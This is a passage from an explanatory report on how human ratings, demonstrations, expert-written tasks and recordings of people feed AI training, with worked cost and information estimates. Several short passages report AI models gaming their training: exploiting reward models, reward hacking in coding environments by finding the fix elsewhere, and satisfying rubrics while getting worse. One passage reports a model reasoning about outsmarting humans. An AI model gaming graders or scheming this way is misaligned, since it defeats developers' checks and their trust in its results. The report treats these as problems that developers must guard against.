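Preference tests may also miss skills that need more training. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that earlier open models did well in chat evaluations but lagged in mathematics and in following precise instructions. Tülu 3 is a published set of data, code and methods for post-training, and its developers say it closes the gap between open recipes and commercial laboratories' secret ones. They credit careful data curation, rigorous experiments, new methods and better infrastructure. If that is right, some human effort has moved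 from writing answers to choosing data and checking how it affects the model.

### Which judgments people still make

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the use of AI feedback spread from rating preferences to evaluating finished systems and grading attempts against rubrics. A 2026 statistical review with the same title treats the AI judge as a cheap but biased proxy for a human rater. It cites research from 2026 on combining many AI labels with a few good human ones.

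Human ratings are still useful for detecting and correcting an AI judge's bias. Suppose people like the answers of an old and a new model equally, but the new model writes longer answers and the AI judge favours longer answers, so it picks the new model 60% of the time. With 100,000 AI ratings, a developer would get 60% with a margin of error of 0.3 points, but that estimate would be 10 points too high. With 400 human ratings, the developer would get about 50%, give or take 5 points. The developer can also have the AI judge rate the same 400 pairs, measure how far its average differs from the human one, and subtract that difference from 60%.

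The gain from combining human and AI ratings depends on how often the AI judge and people disagree. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, the margin falls to about 3 points, as good as 1,100 human ratings alone. If they disagree on 22%, as people and PaLM 2 L did on summaries, the result is only as good as about 480 human ratings. Better statistical methods can get somewhat more out of the same data, but an AI judge has to agree with people very closely before it saves many human ratings in this kind of test. Close agreement seems to matter less in training, since Lee and colleagues got equally good summaries from AI ratings alone.

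The same team warned that a biased judge could pass its biases on to the model it trains, and recommended that trained human experts remain the standard in fields such as medicine and law. Goldman (2024), in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring*, reported in Fortune that companies were already hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists to label data, whereas OpenAI had drawn criticism for using Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. Much of Goldman's evidence comes from executives, including some who sell labelling services. The chief executive of CareYaya, which was building an AI trainer for carers of dementia patients, said that its labelling costs had risen 40% in a year because the work needed gerontologists and experienced carers. He was trying to save money by giving the work to healthcare students and professors.

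## Reasoning models: automatic checking replaces worked answers, and experts write the tasks

Summaries and advice need human raters or AI judges, but a program can grade many mathematics and programming problems by checking the final number or running the code. OpenAI used such problems to train o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI disclosed little about the training, but *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) described the method used by the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, learned to reason without any worked solutions written for its training.

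### Problems and answers without demonstrations

DeepSeek started from a base model, a language model that has only been pretrained. The usual next step was to fine-tune it on demonstrations, here solutions with the steps written out. DeepSeek skipped this because people have to write the demonstrations and often leave out things a model needs to learn, such as checking a result or abandoning a wrong approach. A model trained to copy people may also never find methods that people don't use.

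The supplement to the version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles used in training. People had already written many of these to test students and contestants. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily check a proof written in ordinary language.

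The grader was a set of simple rules. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer or code that passed the tests, and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in their designated places. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. DeepSeek decided against a reward model like InstructGPT's because it had found that the model being trained can learn to exploit one during long training.

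### How the model learns from comparing its own attempts

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used a second network to predict the reward for a whole answer from a partly written one. This is difficult for long reasoning, because the model may later find a mistake and change course. The second network is also usually about as large as the model being trained. DeepSeek avoided using a second network for this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt the same problem several times and judges each attempt against the others.

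If the attempts receive rewards r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the text of the two correct attempts more likely and the text of the other six less likely, in proportion to these advantages. A cap limits how far one update can push a probability, and a penalty discourages moving away from a recent copy of the model.

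As in architecture search, the reward doesn't show which steps helped. A correct attempt may contain a useless detour, and training reinforces the detour along with the rest. But over many attempts, detours also appear in wrong answers, so their effects tend to cancel.

If all eight attempts are correct, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong. In both cases the computer has generated eight long answers, but the model has learned nothing about which approach works better. A problem is therefore useful only while the model solves it sometimes but not always. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 16 attempts include at least one success only 28% of the time, compared with 73% for 64 attempts.

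R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem, and each training step covered 32 problems. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million attempts.

### What R1-Zero learned, and the cost

During training, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each question, accuracy reached 86.7%. The model's answers grew from hundreds of words to thousands, although nobody had asked for longer ones. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

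A model can score well on an old contest because it has seen the questions. DeepSeek removed from the pretraining data about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions, but the filter could not catch paraphrases. R1-Zero's score of 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad is better evidence, because the contest took place after the cutoff for the base model's training data.

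The reinforcement learning took 198 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, or 101,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $202,000. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that pretraining the base model took 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million, so the reinforcement learning added about 4% to the cost. Neither figure includes salaries or preliminary experiments.

Paying people to write full solutions to all 80,000 problems would cost $2 million, ten times as much as the compute, if each solution took half an hour at $50 an hour. The actual saving was probably smaller, because many contest problems have published solutions, though these rarely include the author's failed attempts.

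R1-Zero still depended on human reasoning, because its base model had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code from the web. DeepSeek acknowledges that this training helped the model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of those web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) describes suspicions at OpenAI that DeepSeek had trained on such output deliberately. DeepSeek told the referees of its paper that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

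### Why R1 got some demonstrations back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek went back to the base model to train R1, the model it released as a product, and added some human work to the training.

1. R1-Zero attempted thousands of problems several times each. A program kept readable attempts that reached the correct answer.
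2. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a more natural, conversational style.
3. A language model used their versions as examples and rewrote more attempts the same way. People then checked its output.
4. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on the result and applied reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
5. The new model produced about 600,000 correct solutions. DeepSeek combined them with about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other work, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them.
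6. A final round of reinforcement learning mixed checkable problems with ordinary requests, which reward models scored for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Test | R1-Zero | After step 4's fine-tuning | After step 4's RL | After step 5 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
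| Quality of general answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The first demonstrations made the model much better at following instructions but much worse than R1-Zero at mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the loss to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss on AIME, but the finished R1 still scored nine points below R1-Zero on the olympiad. The demonstrations did little to help the model solve problems, so they seem to have been worth including for the sake of its users.

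InstructGPT's contractors wrote answers from scratch, whereas DeepSeek's annotators edited and checked solutions that a model had already produced. According to the *Nature* supplement, the use of "I" in R1's reasoning mostly reflects these choices by DeepSeek, and it can make the model seem more human and may lead users to trust it more than they should.

DeepSeek had expected trouble from the reward models, and in one test the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps.

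### How little information each attempt provides

A demonstration corrects the model at every word, while an attempt checked only at the end may run to thousands of words and yield a single score. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked out this difference in feedback in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model typically chooses among 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 16 bits of information (2¹⁶ is 65,536). That is the most a model can learn from one token in pretraining. Once it can predict much of the text, it learns less from each token, and Ord puts the amount at about 3 bits. As a rough check, he assumes GPT-4 has about 10¹² weights, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. This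 also gives 3 bits per token.

In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grader, an attempt with a probability p of success provides at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.81 when p is 25%, and only 0.14 when p is 2%. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For tasks that take a software engineer an hour or more, Ord considers a million tokens a reasonable guess, which makes the difference a hundred times larger.

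The published figures for R1-Zero allow a similar estimate per chip-hour. At 3 bits a token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining supplied about 44 trillion bits, or 17 million per chip-hour. In reinforcement learning, each of the 5.3 million attempts supplied at most one bit, a verdict on whether it was correct, which comes to about 53 bits per chip-hour. Reinforcement learning therefore provided roughly 300,000 times less information per chip-hour, yet it raised the AIME score by 62 points.

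Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits and that some information is more useful than other information. Whether an attempt succeeded is always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a stranger's comment on a web page hardly ever is. Partial credit could also provide more than one bit per attempt. He thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth. He expects models to improve on the tasks that developers choose, but to gain fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pretraining runs.

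*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, goes further on the value of each bit. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every token, but most tokens have nothing to do with solving a given problem, so those corrections are noise for that problem, while the final verdict is all signal. The post points out that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts also corrects it at every token, yet works less well than reinforcement learning on the same kind of attempts. If the number of bits were decisive, fine-tuning should work far better.

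Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide experimental support for this in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze a model with 7.6 billion weights, added an adjustment with only 13 trainable numbers, which occupy 26 bytes, and trained those numbers on 7,500 mathematical word problems. The model solved 76% of similar test problems before training, 91% after reinforcement learning and 83% after fine-tuning on written solutions. With 120 trainable numbers, the last two figures were 95% and 84%. Fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trainable numbers.

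So 208 well-chosen bits were enough for most of the improvement. That is too little to contain a method for solving word problems, so the model must already have been able to solve them, and the training must have made it do so more reliably. Morris and colleagues used Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed more trainable numbers for the same result.

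The two sides agree on the practical limit. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that reinforcement learning can't teach a language from scratch and works only when the base model is already close to succeeding. Before using it on an unfamiliar kind of office task, a developer may therefore need mid-training, an extra stage of pretraining on examples that resemble the task. People produce some of those examples, so demonstrators can be needed again, at an earlier stage of training.

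Researchers also disagree about how quickly the compute needed for further gains from reinforcement learning grows. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, estimates from OpenAI's published results that developers need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when the model answers. A constant shortage of information can't explain this, because it would increase the compute needed for every gain by the same factor. Part of the explanation is that answers get longer during training. If the average answer grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply from February 2026, objects that the data behind Ord's estimate are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since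 OpenAI's early reasoning models.

### Tasks, environments and graders

DeepSeek could collect most of its problems from contests and exams. No comparable stock of checkable problems exists for filing expense reports or updating customer records, so people have to build them. In January 2026, Barber and Denain published an account of this business for the research organisation Epoch AI, based on contributions from 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training environments. The sources are anonymous and many sell these environments, but they agree on how the business works.

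As with the spam filter's practice mailbox, the model acts inside an environment, and each task there pairs an instruction with a grader.

| Environment | Task | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a software project at one point in its history | Fix a bug | Whether the failing tests now pass |
| An imitation of Airbnb with invented listings | Find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates | Whether the answer is the right listing |
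| An imitation of Excel | Make a table of revenue by region from raw data | Whether the table matches a reference solution |

One imitation spreadsheet can support hundreds of tasks, but a programming environment often has only one, because setting up another copy of a project is fairly easy.

Tasks have to be set at a suitable difficulty, because GRPO provides no useful training signal when every attempt at a task gets the same score. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2–3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. If it never succeeds, the task may be too hard for now or it may be impossible. A second expert can check by trying to solve it without seeing the answer. Developers can keep some tasks that the model always fails, since these may become useful after it has improved on easier ones. They may drop a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

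The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing what the task's author intended. A model asked to fix a bug might look up the solution online or, if the environment contains the project's whole history, read the later version in which a programmer fixed it. The author then has to block that shortcut, run the model again and look for others, usually for many rounds. Even without such shortcuts, a model can pass the tests with a clumsy repair that will cause problems later.

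For work such as a memo or a medical explanation, the grader is often a language model that applies a rubric. A rubric for valuing a company might give three points if the revenue figures match the company's accounts, give two if the author justifies the discount rate, and deduct five for an invented source. The expert writes the rubric once, and the grader applies it to every attempt. If writing it takes two hours and the model being trained makes 640 attempts, the expert avoids about 107 hours of reading, at ten minutes per attempt. But the expert has to foresee what a good answer will contain, and the model can learn to satisfy the listed criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

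According to Barber and Denain, managing experts is harder than finding them. A supervisor has to keep contractors motivated, check that their tasks can be solved, and make sure they aren't using a chatbot to write the tasks. One founder said that only the difficulty of producing enough good tasks limited the company's revenue. Writing a good task takes knowledge of the profession and long experience with what current models can and can't do, but little knowledge of machine learning.

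When an expert can easily produce a good example but nobody can reliably score a model's attempts, some developers skip the grader and fine-tune the model on the example. Laboratories that trail the leaders reportedly do this more often, because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to set up.

### The professionals who do this work

Specialised start-ups build many of the environments, and the laboratories build others themselves. Companies that began by supplying labelled data, such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, now sell environments and tasks as well. Their advantage is that they can put many qualified people on a project faster than a laboratory could hire them.

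Mercor, which began as a recruitment company, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors, who earned over $85 an hour on average and more than $1.5 million a day in total. At $85 an hour, $1.5 million pays for about 17,600 hours, or 35 minutes a day per contractor. Most of them must have been working a few hours a week or waiting for a project, so the hourly rate is a poor guide to what they earned in a year.

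OpenAI's best-known project of this kind is Project Mercury, which Bloomberg reported in October 2025. More than 100 former investment bankers, from firms including JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, were working on it for $150 an hour. They wrote instructions for the model and built the spreadsheets that junior bankers make for share offerings and company restructurings. Applicants interviewed with a chatbot for about 20 minutes, then took tests on financial statements and financial modelling. Those who got in submitted one spreadsheet a week and corrected it after a reviewer's comments.

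A finished spreadsheet is a demonstration, and a developer can also use it as the reference solution for a grader. So Project Mercury brought back the kind of work that R1-Zero had made unnecessary in mathematics. The bankers earned much higher wages than labellers used to, and they were helping to automate the job that had qualified them for the project.

### Tasks written by models

Developers have begun to automate parts of the task writer's job too. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two contest websites that don't publish their tests, so it had a language model write programs that generated test inputs. It then used old submissions to filter the tests, throwing out any that a known correct solution failed and selecting those that exposed errors in known wrong solutions. Programs also generated some of DeepSeek's logic puzzles.

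*Absolute Zero*, published by Zhao, Wu and colleagues in May 2025, removed the collection of problems. One model writes the tasks and solves them, somewhat as AlphaGo Zero played both sides. Each task is based on a short Python program, for instance one that sorts a list and drops the last item, so [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2]. The model may have to work out the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from examples. In every case, running the code shows whether the answer is right.

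The model also gets a reward for each task it writes, equal to 1 minus the average success rate, or zero if no attempt succeeds. A task solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one solved in all eight earns nothing. The program thus sets the difficulty, which people who write environments do by trial and error.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights this way. Its average score on standard mathematics and programming tests rose by about ten points to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, although the comparable models had trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Zhao and colleagues still chose the three kinds of task and the rules for a valid program, and they had to read what the models wrote. One version, based on a Llama model, produced reasoning about outsmarting less intelligent humans, and the researchers concluded that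 such training needs supervision.

The method works because a Python interpreter gives the correct output for any program that runs, including a new one. It would be harder to apply to the bankers' spreadsheets, because software can confirm that a balance sheet balances but can't check whether a five-year growth forecast is sensible. Automatically built environments have a similar weakness. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the imitation websites on sale were useless because their makers had used a language model to write the code and had not removed the bugs.

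## Games, office software and robots: learning from recordings of people at work

An office agent or a robot can improve through reinforcement learning only if it already succeeds sometimes, and the obvious way to get it that far is to have it imitate people. But the web contains few usable records of what people do with a mouse, a keyboard or their hands. A Go record lists every move, while a video of someone playing a computer game or folding a shirt shows only the results of their actions, so either somebody has to record the actions or a model has to infer them.

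### Inferring keystrokes from Minecraft videos

In the game Minecraft, players gather materials and build tools in an open world, and many of them post videos of it. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, turned these videos into demonstrations for a model at OpenAI. They first hired players through Upwork for $20 an hour and gave them a version of the game that recorded every keystroke and mouse movement along with the picture, 20 times a second. They then used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, which works out from a video what the player did. For a clip with frames o₁, …, o_T, it estimates

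p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T),

the probability of each possible action a at time t, given the frames before and after it. A model that plays the game has only the earlier frames, so it has to estimate p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ). That is much harder, because it must learn what a player would want to do next. The inverse model only has to notice, for example, that the inventory has just opened, so the player must have pressed E. It needed about a hundredth as much data as a model that learned to play directly from the same recordings, and it identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly in recordings it had not seen.

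Baker and colleagues found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video through a web search. They removed footage with logos, players' faces or other versions of the game, which left about 70,000 hours. To do this they trained a support vector machine on CLIP's features, using 8,800 images that Mechanical Turk workers labelled for $320. The inverse model then supplied the missing actions for all the remaining video, and a second model with 0.5 billion weights learned to imitate them.

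So each paid hour made about 36 hours of web video usable. In a smaller experiment, labels from an inverse model trained on only 100 paid hours worked about as well, which would raise the figure to 700 hours of video per paid hour. The 1,962 paid hours cost about $40,000, while recording 70,000 hours at the same wage would have cost $1.4 million. Training the second model took nine days on 720 V100 graphics chips, or about $156,000 at the $1 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. OpenAI spent about the same amount on contractors, roughly $160,000 in total, because it also recorded a good deal of play for other experiments and some that it never used.

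The imitating model learned to fell trees and hunt animals, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After further training on 420 hours of recordings of contractors building houses, which cost about $8,000, it also began to make stone tools.

The team then used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller version to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, and rewarded it for each item needed along the way. After 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, the model made the pickaxe in 2.5% of them, compared with 12% for human players, and collected diamonds slightly more often than people. A model that started with random weights, without training on the recordings, earned almost no reward because it had hardly any successes to learn from. Getting a single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, and a model that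 chose at random whether to attack would manage this once in 2⁶⁰ tries.

### Recording office work

Baker and colleagues suggested also applying their method to computer use. An office agent receives an instruction and a screenshot and returns an action, such as clicking a certain point or typing some text. It can learn by imitating a recorded working session, which pairs each screenshot with the action that followed. The web has plenty of software tutorials, but inferring actions from them is probably harder than in Minecraft. Copying a cell with a keyboard shortcut may change almost nothing on the screen, and using a menu can produce the same result.

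In April 2026 Meta began installing a program called the Model Capability Initiative on its US employees' work computers. According to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*, which cites Reuters, the program logs mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related applications and occasionally takes screenshots. News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training* reports that a memo said AI models still had difficulty with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that staff could help just by doing their daily work.

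Such recordings are cheap because the company already pays for the work. If 10,000 employees used the listed programs for five hours a day, Meta would collect 50,000 hours of recordings a day, not far short of all the video that OpenAI's Minecraft model learned from. Meta's recordings would also include the actual keystrokes. Meta does not appear to have published figures on how much the recordings improve its agents.

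The employees objected. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* reports that they could not opt out at first. Meta had also announced plans to cut a tenth of its workforce from 20 May, and its chief technology officer had told staff that agents would eventually do most of the work. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that over 1,500 people signed a petition and Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption. *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that three weeks later Meta decided to pause the whole programme because of security concerns. Meta had said that safeguards protected sensitive content and that it would use the data only for training.

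In January 2026, News Ghana reported that OpenAI was taking a different approach by asking contractors to upload presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs, with confidential material removed. These files give a model examples of finished work, but not the steps that produced it. Keystroke logs record the steps, though they don't show whether the result was any good. An agent that has learned the basic steps from recordings can then practise in environments that experts build for office tasks.

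### Demonstrating a task to a robot

Robot developers have mostly recorded actions by teleoperation. An operator steers the robot's arms, for example with hand controllers, while a computer stores the camera images, joint positions and commands. In imitation learning, a model learns to predict the next commands from the images and an instruction. An hour of recording takes at least an hour of the operator's time and the robot's, and somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt. The robotics company Generalist AI says operators move slowly because they can't feel what the robot touches, often can't see it well and have to cope with a delay.

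Even when the demonstrations are good, a robot trained by imitation can also make a small error that puts it in a position no careful operator ever got into, where the model has no example of how to recover. Failed attempts contain such positions, but a model that imitates failures along with successes learns a mixture of the two.

Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, deals with this by giving the model a rating of each recording's quality. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 5 billion weights on demonstrations, failed attempts, videos of people, and autonomous runs by earlier robot models. People rated the recorded attempts from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes, and the model received these labels along with the instruction. When the robot is in use, the operator asks for an attempt rated 5 with no mistakes. The annotators' work lets developers use recordings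 they might otherwise have thrown away, including ones made without a demonstrator.

With this training, π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data. It did about as well as expert operators controlling that robot on the same task for the first time. People can also coach it in words, for example by telling it each step of getting a sweet potato into an air fryer. The team then trains the model on those instructions so that it can generate them itself. This replaces some teleoperation with talking, which is quicker and doesn't need a skilled operator.

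### How success depends on hours of recording

The stock of recordings has grown very quickly. The figure below for π0, an early Physical Intelligence model, comes from an unsigned web article, *Do Scaling Laws Apply to Robotics?*, and is the least reliable. The companies published the other figures themselves, in Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, its later announcement of GEN-1, and a press release by Dyna Robotics (2026).

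| Model | Announced | Hours of recording | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2024 | Over 10,000 | Operated robots |
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | Wore recording devices |
| GEN-1 | April 2026 | Over 500,000 | Wore recording devices |
| DYNA-2 | August 2026 | Over 1 million | Wore cameras |

Most of this growth came from recording people without a robot. Generalist AI had described its recordings as robot data, but in April 2026 it said that it had pretrained both GEN-0 and GEN-1 without any robot data. People wear cheap devices during ordinary activities in homes, warehouses and workplaces, so recording no longer occupies a robot and they can work at their normal speed. DYNA-2 learned from egocentric video, which is filmed by a camera on the wearer's head or body. The model learns to predict the next frame and the next action, and a few hours of data from a particular robot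 then adapt it to that robot.

Generalist AI measured how the amount of pretraining data D affects a model's error L in predicting the next action, after further training on a given task. It reports a power law,

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α,

where D_c and α are constants fitted for each task. If α were 0.1, for instance, doubling the data would reduce the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. More recordings also helped only if the model was large enough. Models with 1 billion weights soon stopped improving, while those with 6 or 7 billion continued. In this range, compute and recordings seem to be complements.

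A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that the robot finishes the job, so success rates are a better test. GEN-1 needs about one hour of robot data per task. Generalist AI reports an average success rate of 99% for GEN-1, 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining. These averages match the results of just three tasks: packing phones, folding boxes and servicing robot vacuum cleaners. GEN-1 also had better training methods than GEN-0, so its 35-point gain is not due to the extra recordings alone, and the company acknowledges that some other tasks fall short of 99%. Dyna Robotics reports that more pretraining raised success on high-precision manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90% with the same task-specific data. This comparison is cleaner, but it comes from a product announcement, and no outside group appears to have checked either company's results.

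For very simple tasks, a demonstration can now be as short as a few seconds. In Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, a person demonstrates a task once, for 3 to 12 seconds, usually with a pair of handheld grippers. The model receives the recording as part of its input, much as GPT-3 received worked examples, and its weights don't change. It succeeded in 59% of attempts on average over ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Five minutes of demonstrations and a very short round of training raised this to 83%.

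The saving per task depends on how many tasks share the pretraining. If 1,000 tasks share GEN-1's 500,000 hours, each accounts for 500 hours, close to the 550 hours of task-specific data used for GEN-0's best results. At the $20 an hour that OpenAI paid its Minecraft players, 500,000 hours would cost $10 million, though the companies may pay less, especially when people wear the devices while doing their usual jobs.

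### Demonstrations from simulators and video models

Simulators can generate training data in place of demonstrators, but *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists several difficulties. Engineers have to build each scene, simulators handle liquids and objects with moving parts badly, and a model that works in the simulator often does worse on a real robot. The movements usually come from a planning program or from variations on human demonstrations, which limits their variety. Developers still use such data. Nvidia's robot model GR00T N1, for example, trained on 88 hours of real recordings and 780,000 synthetic ones, according to *Do Scaling Laws Apply to Robotics?*

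DreamGen, also from Nvidia, uses a video-generating model instead of a simulator.

1. The team fine-tunes the video model on teleoperated recordings, so that it learns how the robot looks and moves.
2. Someone photographs a scene and writes an instruction, such as watering the flowers, and the video model generates a film of the robot doing it.
3. An inverse dynamics model infers the robot's commands from the film, as OpenAI's did for Minecraft.
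4. The robot model trains on the films and the inferred commands.

Jang and colleagues had 2,884 recordings of a humanoid robot picking things up and putting them down, all made in one place. They generated 50 videos for each of 14 new actions. GR00T N1, fine-tuned only on the real recordings, averaged 11.2% on these actions, partly because it could get half the points for pouring from a bottle just by picking it up. Training on the generated videos raised the average to 43.2%, with scores ranging from 10% for closing a lunchbox to 95% for watering flowers. In places the robot had never been, the average rose from 0% to 28.5%.

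These gains are large and required no additional teleoperation, but most attempts still failed, and the tasks were simple. For one test in a simulated kitchen, the team generated 240,000 films in 54 hours on 1,500 L40 graphics chips, using 81,000 GPU-hours. At $1 per GPU-hour, each film would cost about 34 cents, roughly what an operator on $20 an hour earns in a minute. Generated demonstrations of short movements are therefore not obviously cheaper than real ones, though they save the robot's time and the trip to each new place. Success in the kitchen test also rose only with the logarithm of the number of films, so each equal gain required several times as many films as the last.

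Later systems also use generated scenes as instructions. While π0.7 controls a robot, an image model with 14 billion parameters generates images of what the robot's cameras should see a few moments later, such as a hand correctly placed on the refrigerator door. These images can be more precise than a verbal command, and no person has to supply them. Generalist AI gave GEN-1.5 demonstrations recorded entirely in a simulator, and the model then carried out the task on a real robot, although its pretraining had included no simulated data. For some tasks, a program that controls a simulated robot can therefore replace the human demonstrator.

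### Practice on real robots

Reinforcement learning on the robot itself avoids the errors of simulators and video models. Developers already use it to improve robots that first learned from people. GEN-1, which combines it with several other methods, assembles a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models, and can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. Recordings of a robot's successful practice can also replace human demonstrations in training the next model. Physical Intelligence had used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for jobs such as making espresso. Ai and colleagues included recordings of robots trained by reinforcement learning in π0.7's data, and it matched the specialists without extra training for each task.

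But robots practise in real time. The Minecraft model's 1.3 million episodes come to about 217,000 hours of play, and OpenAI could run many copies of the game at once, faster than a person plays it. One robot would have to run continuously for 25 years to practise for that long. A thousand robots would need nine days if none wore out or broke anything. If a person took 30 seconds to reset the scene and judge each attempt, 1.3 million attempts would also require about 10,800 hours of human work.

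Training on recordings of people is similarly limited by how fast people can make them. GEN-0's training system could process 6.85 years of recordings (about 60,000 hours) in a day, while Generalist AI was collecting about 10,000 new hours a week. More chips would let the system process existing recordings faster, but at that rate people would still need six weeks to record what it could already process in a day.

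Scoring is expensive because few household or factory tasks come with an exact test. A program can check whether a Minecraft player has a diamond pickaxe, but it can't as easily check whether a shirt is neatly folded. Jang and colleagues had models judge whether generated videos followed the instruction, and their judgments agreed closely with people's. The same models sometimes misjudged whether a movement was physically realistic, an error that could teach a robot an impossible grip.

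The right result also differs between workplaces. One laundry may want shirts folded in thirds and another in half, and a robot can't learn which from general practice, so the customer has to specify it, often by example. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in which companies upload their own data and Physical Intelligence supplies the computers to adapt its latest models to it. Customers no longer need their own machine-learning infrastructure, but they still have to collect the data.

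## AI research itself: how far compute can stand in for researchers

The researchers who developed these methods also use compute in their own work, much of it for experiments, such as training a small model with and without a change to see whether it helps. More recently, researchers have begun to run AI agents that write code, launch experiments and analyse the results. Compute might therefore save researchers' time by letting a smaller team test more ideas, or by running agents that do part of the team's work. Economists have tried to measure how far experiments can replace researchers. The figures on agents come mostly from the companies that develop them.

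### Experiments in place of researchers

A laboratory with few chips has to think hard about which experiments to run. With more chips, a smaller team can try every plausible variation and keep the best. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how far this exchange can go at the companies that train the largest models. They describe research with a CES production function (CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution), a standard formula for combining two inputs:

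F(K, L) = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is the compute used for research, L is researchers' labour, and F is the effective research effort that the two produce together. The weight of compute is γ, a number between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is σ, and when σ = 1 the formula for F becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

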